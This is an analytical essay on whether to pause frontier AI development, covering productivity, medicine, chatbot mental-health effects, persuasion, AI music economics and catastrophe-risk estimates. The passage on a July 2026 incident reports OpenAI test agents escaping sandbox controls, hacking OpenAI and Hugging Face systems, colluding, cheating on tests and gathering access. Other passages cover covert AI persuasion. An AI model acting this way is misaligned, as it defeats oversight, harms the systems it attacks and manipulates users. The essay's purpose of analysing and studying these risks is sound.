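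In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists used data on over 36,000 programmers. They found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier paper's result fits the idea that programmers spent two days finding a way back to ChatGPT. Neither paper shows how a month without ChatGPT would affect productivity, because many people got around the ban.

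The interruption of 2026 is closer to a pause, since it affected only the strongest models. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Customers could switch to an older Claude model or to a competitor, so for those 19 days they lost the difference between the best model and the next best, which is small for many tasks. No published study appears to have measured that difference.

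Losing a model is still different from getting one late, because a company that has built its software around a model has to find a replacement, test it and perhaps rewrite instructions at short notice. An interruption can therefore do more harm per day than a delay, though that harm can also be smaller than the benefit the service provides. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-support workers whose AI assistant occasionally broke down. During the outages, workers who had been using the assistant still did better than colleagues who had never used it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Nineteen days is also too short to reveal the discoveries that a stronger model would have made possible over several years.

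### What existing models can still deliver

Much of the benefit in these studies does not require a stronger model. In the Copilot trial, workers at different firms had the same software, but the share of weeks in which they used it ranged from 6% at one firm to 75% at another. With current models, Kenyan clinicians could follow good advice more often, teachers could copy the course designs that worked, and students could ask for explanations instead of finished essays. The share of American adults using AI rose from 48% in early 2025 to 56% late that year, so many adults had still not started.

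All of this could continue during a capability pause, and some of it might go faster. Firms that expect a better model in three months have a reason to put off reorganizing around the current one, and a pause would remove that reason.

Research mathematics is different because wider use of the AI models mathematicians already had in 2025 would probably not have produced the recent proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong by the user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. On December 2, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, that came from a model it had not released. A halt to training might have delayed that result, but a ban on deployment alone would not have.

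It is hard to put a dollar value on a proof, though some proofs have practical consequences. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can even slightly improve on the standard approximate methods (on the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP), so researchers can stop looking for one. Most of the benefit of such work comes later, through other research that builds on it, so neither consumer surplus nor productivity data will include it for a long time.

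### Medicines and the time that trials take

Drug development needs strong models at the start, but the clinical trials that follow take years. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before approval, but the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Neither a pause nor a stronger language model next spring would change that timeline much.

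Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Suppose finding a candidate takes four years and testing it takes seven and a half. If AI cut the search to one year, the total would fall from 11.5 years to 8.5, and even an instant search would leave 7.5. Once AI is good at finding candidates, further progress there saves little time because testing accounts for most of the wait.

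A six-month delay in the next model could postpone a drug by six months, if that model was going to find it. But trials may become a bottleneck. Amodei expects AI to send so many candidates to regulators that, without reform, it will "jam or overload" the system. Suppose there is room to start trials of 100 drugs a year and AI supplies 150. The backlog could then fill every trial slot during a six-month gap in new candidates. The delay would do harm mainly because the candidates tested would be worse than those a newer model would have found.

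AI could also shorten the trials. Amodei lists simulations that predict whether a drug is toxic, better choice of doses, and control groups built partly from existing data, which would reduce the number of volunteers needed. Drugs with large effects need smaller trials anyway. If these methods need stronger models to be reliable, a pause would delay every drug whose trials they could have shortened. Regulators would also have to accept the methods, but they could start writing standards for them during a pause.

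Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years goes far beyond any result in the trials. In the Kenyan trial, the model gave mostly good advice, but the researchers could not show that it reduced treatment failures. The forecast could still be right, since it is about new medicines from much stronger models, but this means the largest benefit anyone claims for AI is based on judgment rather than measurement. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, but he made the forecast in an essay that calls for slower progress, so it is not simply a sales pitch.

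The length of trials makes the forecast easier to check. He published it in September 2026, so the ten years end in September 2036. If trials take seven to eight years, cures for most major diseases would have to enter testing by about 2028 or 2029. For the five-year version, they would have had to enter testing in 2023 or 2024, so it can come true only if approval becomes much faster.

Testing the forecast could start with a list of the diseases that count as major and a definition of a cure. If the forecast is on track, drug candidates for most of those diseases should be in trials by 2029. Candidates that came from AI should pass the middle and late stages, which test whether a drug works, clearly more often than earlier drugs did. The time from first human dose to approval should also be falling. If there are many more candidates but they fail as often as before, AI will have sped up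 only the cheap part of drug development. The best evidence would be a fall in deaths from these diseases, but it will arrive too late to inform a decision about a pause now.

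## Weigh what conversation and song generation do for people now

The cures that Amodei expects are years away, but human-like conversation and song composition, the two abilities that news reports highlighted in 2023, already have a mass market. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and more than 100 million people have tried Suno, a service that turns a written description into a finished recording. Researchers can therefore study the benefits and harms of both directly. To weigh a capability pause, we need to know how much it would change those benefits and harms.

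### What people talk to chatbots about

The largest study of chatbot use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), draws on OpenAI's own records. It used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier, though work messages also more than tripled because total use grew so fast. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information or writing, and about 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

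A ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, also from 2025, had put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. He based it on posts and articles from the internet, and people are probably more likely to post about getting comfort from a chatbot than about using one to fix a spreadsheet. Chatterji and colleagues think his sample was unrepresentative, and their own is clearly better. Still, ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

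The 1.9% figure may also undercount companionship, since the software sorted messages by topic and someone can treat a chatbot as a friend while asking it what to cook. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) covers users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Among those who did not name companionship as their main use, 46.8% still described their relationship with the chatbot in words associated with companionship. That share is surely lower among ChatGPT users, most of whom did not come to chat with a character. More seriously, Chatterji and colleagues left out everyone who gave an age under 18, and minors are at the center of the worst cases.

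Personal use kept growing and the work share of consumer messages kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) looks at India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where personal use dominates and coursework is about as common as work. In a growing share of conversations there, people share thoughts or feelings without asking for anything. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants mostly treated the chatbot as an assistant or advisor, but the share of messages in which they treated it as a companion rose slowly. Of these messages, 43.3% were role play and 24.3% were about mental health.

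Most users get ordinary practical help, and the surveys of consumer surplus already include its value. The evidence of serious benefit or harm from conversation itself comes from a much smaller group, who turn to a chatbot for help with loneliness or illness.

### Chatbots as therapists

Many of these people say it helped. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) classifies posts on the largest internet forum about ChatGPT. Personal stories of benefit make up 1.8% of all posts, but 20% of posts about therapy and 4.9% of posts about companionship. One poster found the chatbot more patient than a human therapist, and another defended using it for therapy because therapists are so expensive. But someone whom a chatbot made worse may not come back to write about it, so trials are more informative.

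The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to about half for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list.

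After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the groups, about 3.7 points at eight weeks. That is less than half of the improvement users would have noticed, but it is still a large effect for a month of treatment. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

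A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing yet and may put off looking for other help. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* therefore calls for trials that compare such chatbots with an active treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) piloted a comparison of this kind in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, a trial will often miss differences smaller than half a standard deviation, so a bigger study is needed to find out whether a specialized chatbot beats a general one.

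Therabot also had staff reading the messages, whereas ChatGPT's users have no clinician doing so. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that the chatbot had written.

None of this benefit required a frontier model. Therabot ran on adapted versions of open models from 2023 that were weaker than GPT-4. The first trial of a mental health chatbot, which predates those models, tested Woebot, a chatbot that followed scripts written by people, on college students for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who only received information, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. That review covers 14 studies and finds consistent short-term gains for depression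 but mixed results for anxiety. Therapy chatbots most need larger trials and human monitoring of their users, both of which could go ahead during a capability pause.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which researchers at OpenAI and MIT looked for harm from ordinary use. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or free).

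In the week-by-week results, neither voice clearly changed loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, or problematic use, and neither did the type of conversation. But people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average were 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4. They also socialized a little less, depended more on the chatbot, and had more problematic use.

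Participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but something else, such as a breakup in the second week, could still have increased both loneliness and use. Loneliness fell slightly from week to week across the experiment, but since everyone had a chatbot, we can't tell whether it would have fallen without one.

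The average effect is tiny even if all of it is causal. But a few people could be seriously harmed without changing the average much, and 981 participants are too few to detect a harm that affects one user in ten thousand.

### Suicidal users and the base rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates how often such cases occur. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

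Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that out of a million users, 500 are planning suicide, and OpenAI's software catches 90% of them, or 450. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, such as novelists and worried friends, which adds about 1,000 people. The software would then flag 1,450 users, or 0.145%, and more than two thirds of the flags would be false. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot when conversations are this rare. For the same reason, a rule that ChatGPT must alert the family of every flagged user would mostly alert families of users who were not planning suicide.

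Suicidal planning was also common before chatbots. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them planned for five or six weeks of that year, about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide in an average week, the same share as OpenAI found. The match is partly luck, since nobody knows the right number of weeks and ChatGPT's users live all over the world. But it means the 1.2 million could all have been in danger already, and the figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made safer or less safe.

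How a conversation with a language model affects someone depends a lot on the model's replies. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of its answers met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. The improvement came from retraining a model to behave better, which a capability pause would normally allow.

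### Lawsuits and age limits

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother and that OpenAI rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

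These are allegations, and we can't tell from a lawsuit how many deaths would have happened anyway or how many people a chatbot talked out of suicide. But they suggest how harm could happen. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and people in distress may well have the longest ones.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access to these chats by November 25, less than a month later. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The rule depends on how well the company can tell users' ages, and some teenagers must have lost chats they enjoyed that did them no harm. But it dealt with the danger at once. The 2023 letter's proposed pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would probably not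 have affected Character.AI.

### Persuasion

Conversation can also change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Whether that is good or bad depends on the cause, since a charity raising money for malaria nets and a swindler can use the same ability.

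People in such experiments know that the chatbot is meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion, the more worrying case, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

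The low figure for secret persuasion is reassuring, but it may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company's chatbot secretly tried to persuade hundreds of millions of users. That would require the company to cooperate or to miss something serious, so independent audits of what chatbots tell people about politics look like the obvious protection.

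The earlier paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when told how to argue. Training the underlying model with ten times as much compute shifted opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A pause on larger models would therefore somewhat slow the growth in persuasiveness, but anyone could still train existing models to persuade.

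### How people make and hear AI songs

Song generators such as Suno and Udio produce whole recordings, including the singing. A Suno user describes a song or supplies the lyrics and gets two versions. The newest models can change a single line or chorus and accept audio, images and video as a starting point, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno has more than two million paying subscribers and passed $300 million in yearly revenue in February 2026.

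For most users, generating songs is a hobby, and many of their songs would never have existed otherwise. Some professionals do it too, such as the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, who uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers. No survey of consumer surplus seems to cover song generators separately, but users already pay roughly $300 million for them, so the value to users must be at least that.

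Listeners have shown much less interest than makers. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, as Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company. Yet these tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone used software to play tracks over and over to collect royalties. If that share still holds, people really listening to AI music account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the share could be higher elsewhere. (The company also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.)

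The low share does not prove that people can hear the difference. In a test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Someone who flipped a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of the participants did. These three songs must have misled people, and another three might not have, so the result is weak evidence about AI music as a whole.

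In the 2026 *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their libraries. These were not the people surveyed, and one track among hundreds was enough to count, but many listeners are clearly mistaken. Four in five people want labels on AI music. Deezer has labeled it since June 2025 and plans to let users hide it from search results before the end of 2026.

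### Lost income and lost value

Musicians worry more about money, and 69% of people in the same survey agree that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods. According to the most quoted forecast, nearly 25% of music creators' income will be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion a year. The forecast comes from a 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers.

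The forecast makes the strong assumptions that regulation will not change and that by 2028 AI music will take about 20% of the revenue of streaming services and 60% of that of music libraries, which sell background tracks for films and advertisements. Genuine listening to AI music on Deezer would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach 20% of plays. The figure for libraries is easier to believe, since a company that needs background music may not care who played it, and Deezer's data do not cover that market. CISAC's members also have an interest in a high estimate, and the study predates the licensing deals that now bring in some money.

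Even if the forecast is right, €4 billion of lost income does not mean that society loses €4 billion. When a customer pays a composer less, the customer keeps the difference. Economists call this a transfer. Society loses overall only if some people lose more than others gain.

Suppose a composer charges a shop €500 for a jingle and could have earned €300 by teaching in the same time, so the job leaves the composer €200 better off. A song generator charges €20 for the jingle, and running it costs €5.

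| | Composer's jingle | Equally good AI jingle | Worse AI jingle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the shop | €700 | €700 | €350 |
| Price | €500 | €20 | €20 |
| Cost of making it | €300 | €5 | €5 |
| Shop's gain | €200 | €680 | €330 |
| Maker's gain | €200 | €15 | €15 |
| Total gain | €400 | €695 | €345 |

If the AI jingle is equally good, the composer is €200 worse off, but society gains €295 because the composer can spend the time teaching. If the AI jingle is only half as good, the shop still prefers it, since the shop gains €330 instead of €200. But society is €55 worse off, because the composer loses more than the shop and the AI company gain together. If the composer can't find any other work and has no use for the free time, the original jingle cost society almost nothing to make. The total gain from the original is then €700, so even an equally good AI version leaves society €5 worse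 off.

Fraud is simpler. If someone spends €200 on software that steals €1,000 in royalties, musicians lose €1,000, but the net loss is only the €200 that went into the theft. (Most people would also refuse to count a thief's gain as a benefit, in which case the loss is the full €1,000.)

Transfers from composers to customers still matter, because a composer who loses a third of a small income may suffer more than thousands of customers gain from slightly cheaper jingles. Listeners may also lose out later if fewer people take up composing and good songs never get written, though nobody has measured this. But anyone who counts €4 billion a year as the harm from AI music and weighs it against a consumer surplus that includes the customers' savings is comparing two different things.

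### Copyright cases and licenses

GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, has won two cases in the Munich Regional Court. In November 2025 the court found that OpenAI should have bought licenses for song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests, as GEMA's *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI* describes. OpenAI has appealed.

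The second case, against Suno, was about melodies. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and had taken them from YouTube. *GEMA v Suno* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, describes the court's July 2026 ruling. Short, open-ended prompts had produced recognizable versions of the songs, and the court concluded that the model's weights contained them and that storing those weights on German servers was itself copying. It rejected Suno's argument that users were responsible because of their prompts. It also judged the training in the United States under American law, found that the "fair use" exception did not apply, and ordered Suno to stop using the songs for training there. Suno can still appeal. In the United States, where Universal and Sony are suing the company, the courts had not ruled on fair use by August, according to Music Business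 Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026).

Other record companies have made deals. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and the music companies BMG and Believe followed in 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno then trained new models from scratch, partly on licensed music, and retired the old ones on September 9. Suno now shares revenue with these partners, though nobody has published the terms. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and adopted stricter rules that bar users from downloading their songs or publishing them elsewhere.

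The money may not reach the people who made the recordings. The American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal in June 2026, alleging that the labels license tracks to AI companies without paying or telling the musicians who played on them. The sums are also small so far. If Suno handed over half its revenue, that would be about $150 million a year, less than 5% of what CISAC fears creators will lose. License fees are also mostly a transfer from AI companies and their customers to rights holders. The case for the fees is that it's fair to pay people whose work went into the product, and that payment gives those people a reason to keep making music.

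### What a pause on stronger models would change

Most of these harms come from products that already exist, and a capability pause would leave those products running. Character.AI's teenage users needed an age limit, suicidal users need better replies and sometimes a person to talk to, and composers need licenses or some other support. A badly designed pause could prevent some fixes. Suno replaced its unlicensed models by training new ones, so a ban on all training would have kept the old ones in service. None of the proposals for a pause would ban all training.

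Supporters of a pause can answer that rules for products arrive too late when the products change so fast. GEMA's case against Suno took 18 months. The ruling reportedly covered versions 3.5 and 4, and Suno retired its old models six weeks after it. The OpenAI and MIT experiment tested GPT-4o, which is no longer available in ChatGPT. If new models came out more slowly, courts, regulators and researchers would have time to examine a model while people were still using it. That would be a benefit, though a smaller one in music, because a pause would probably exempt song generators.

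They can also argue that stronger models will make the harms worse. A companion that remembers years of conversation and always finds the right words could be harder to leave than today's, and better songs could make CISAC's forecast come true sooner. More compute does make models somewhat more persuasive, but OpenAI found that its updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide. A pause that had kept everyone on GPT-4o would probably have done some harm in such conversations.

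Whether a stronger model is a safer companion depends a lot on what its developer trains it to do. A company that earns more when people talk to its models for longer has a reason to train them to encourage attachment, and it can do that with the models it already has.

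## Estimate the danger and how much of it extra time would remove

The best-known reason supporters of a pause give is that models stronger than today's could cause a catastrophe, and that extra time would make one less likely. Most published figures bear only on the first claim, because they are estimates of p₀, the probability of catastrophe without a pause, and not of p₁, the probability with one.

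### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom answered one of three questions about extinction.

| What is the probability that ... | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
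| they do so within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it? | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The last row is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

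Reports of the survey usually give the median, but the mean fits the expected-value formula better. If we treat every respondent as equally likely to be right, the probability to use is their average answer, about 16%. Suppose nine people say 1% and one says 91%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 10% because it includes a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right. However, a few careless or extreme answers can raise the mean a lot.

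Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and nobody knows whether the other 85% were more or less worried. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Thinking about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which fits either explanation. Estimates can also vary greatly depending on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% beforehand.

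Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays a different objection, that preoccupation with speculative dangers distracts from the harm AI already does through discrimination or loss of privacy. That is a reason to care about those harms too, but it doesn't help us judge whether 5% is too high.

A better reason for doubt is that researchers' forecasts change quickly. In the fourteen months before this survey, their expected date for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded. They also answered before AI agents could do much.

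Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster, and 27% the current speed. So although researchers as a group take extinction seriously, they do not agree that going slower would help.

### Forecasters and the 75% example

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median estimate was 12% among AI experts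 and about 2% among superforecasters. These figures are low partly because a permanent loss of control that left most people alive would not count as a catastrophe.

Nobody has a track record of predictions about 2100, so the superforecasters' record on other questions isn't enough reason to side with them. Good forecasters also disagree with each other. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. In 2023, the tournament's organizers brought together a small group of skeptics and a group of worried participants to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters.

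The AI Futures Project's figure of 75% reflects the judgment of a worried group, not a survey or measurement. The group gave it "for the sake of example" when explaining how a cap on risk might work. It imagined that outside assessors had studied a takeoff, meaning the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group calls itself highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

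The 75% estimate is also narrower than the survey estimates, because it applies only if takeoff happens and nobody slows it. A researcher who says 5% may be assuming that governments will step in, or that the most dangerous systems are far away. Someone could accept the 75% figure and still give a much lower probability overall.

The example improves on the surveys in one way, by including a figure for the alternative. With a cap on risk, the assessors would expect about a 40% chance of takeover while the United States stayed ahead of China. That is 35 percentage points lower than without the cap, though both estimates are illustrative.

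The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a similar comparison for a smaller danger, cybercrime. Experts predicted that losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. This difference may not be the effect of a policy to slow AI, since a world with slow progress might differ in other ways, such as having less money to steal. No large survey appears to have asked how likely extinction would be with and without a specified pause.

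### The incident of July 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei describes adds to the evidence from forecasts by showing how current models can behave. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". Agents that were supposed to work separately instead cooperated and adopted one another's goals. Some noted that their actions might be unauthorized but carried on, while others refused to take part.

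The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher thought there was a less than 50% chance that any leading AI system would "take actions to attain power" by 2043. The agents' behavior in July 2026 was arguably already a mild case of this.

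More reassuringly, a good part of the danger came from failing to use existing precautions. The models were running with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's setup and instructions, models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often in some cases. The company's current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests. One team at OpenAI had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who dealt with the first security problem in July did not know what those signs meant.

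How much an incident like this should change an estimate depends on how much more likely it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose someone put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, from 5:95 to 15:95, raising the estimate to about 14%. Someone who thinks such incidents are about equally likely in both worlds should hardly change their estimate.

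OpenAI responded with a small pause of its own. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, strengthened the security of its research systems, and moved staff to safety work. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in July that companies may have to pace development so society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hardening means fixing the rest of the world's software before stronger models find its vulnerabilities, which is a different use of the time from alignment research.

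### What people could do with the time

Amodei thinks slowing down makes sense now, though it did not in 2023, because researchers can learn far more about alignment from current models. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so nobody could study those behaviors in them.

OpenAI's work since July supports his view. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Researchers could have thought of both goals in 2023, but they had no agents like these to test solutions on.

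Amodei's argument can justify delaying a pause at any time, because next year's models will be more informative than this year's. They will also be more dangerous. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The best time to pause is after models become capable enough to learn from and before they become too dangerous to study, but his argument does not determine exactly when that is.

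Supporters of the 2023 letter argue instead that rules and institutions also take time to build. The Future of Life Institute accepted in March 2023 that the measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a pause would help direct political will toward them and let competing companies coordinate. It cited as a precedent research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists stopped some of these experiments because of possible dangers, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for continuing the research.

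In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought at the time that a six-month pause in training would have very little effect on the pace of progress. He supported the pause almost entirely for its symbolic value and as groundwork for later cooperation.

This reply has held up fairly well, since neither outside audits nor a trial of pacing needed models stronger than GPT-4. The letter called for outside experts to audit AI companies, but Anthropic did not commit to embedded evaluators until September 2026. The AI Futures Project wants the government to try moderate pacing now, partly so that officials learn how to run a stricter version later.

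Governments could have done most of this work, such as training auditors and writing rules, while companies went on training models. The benefit of a pause includes only institutions that would otherwise have come too late or not at all. In the three years after the letter, governments do not seem to have hurried when nothing forced them to. It is much harder to say whether they would have hurried during a pause.

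### Learning before harm becomes irreversible

The economics paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) gives a reason to go slowly that does not depend on anyone doing research. It considers a technology that would make many industries more productive but might cause a disaster. Society learns over time whether the danger is real. An industry that has already adopted the technology may be unable to give it up if the disaster comes, so every early adoption increases the possible damage.

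Suppose a technology would bring each of 100 industries $1 billion a year, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would appear after a year and cost each industry that depends on it $20 billion. If only ten industries adopt it in the first year, the other 90 give up $90 billion but avoid an expected loss of $180 billion (0.1 × 90 × $20 billion). Waiting is worth it even though the flaw probably doesn't exist. If industries could drop the technology for free once the flaw appeared, they would have no reason to wait.

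Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt a new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. When the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast because they don't bear all of the damage.

Other economists have looked for rules that work even if the regulator doesn't know how developers learn about the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments gives the best worst-case guarantee. In later work that Gan cites, Koh and Sanguanmoo reach a similar result for a speed limit that adapts to what people learn.

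Gradual adoption works well against dangers that can be noticed while they are still small, such as bad medical advice or a new kind of fraud. Whether it works against loss of control is less clear. The main model in the July incident was for internal research only, so slower adoption by customers would not have prevented the incident. And if the first sign of the danger is a catastrophe, society learns about it too late. Smaller incidents beforehand would strengthen the case for gradual adoption, provided that people act on them.

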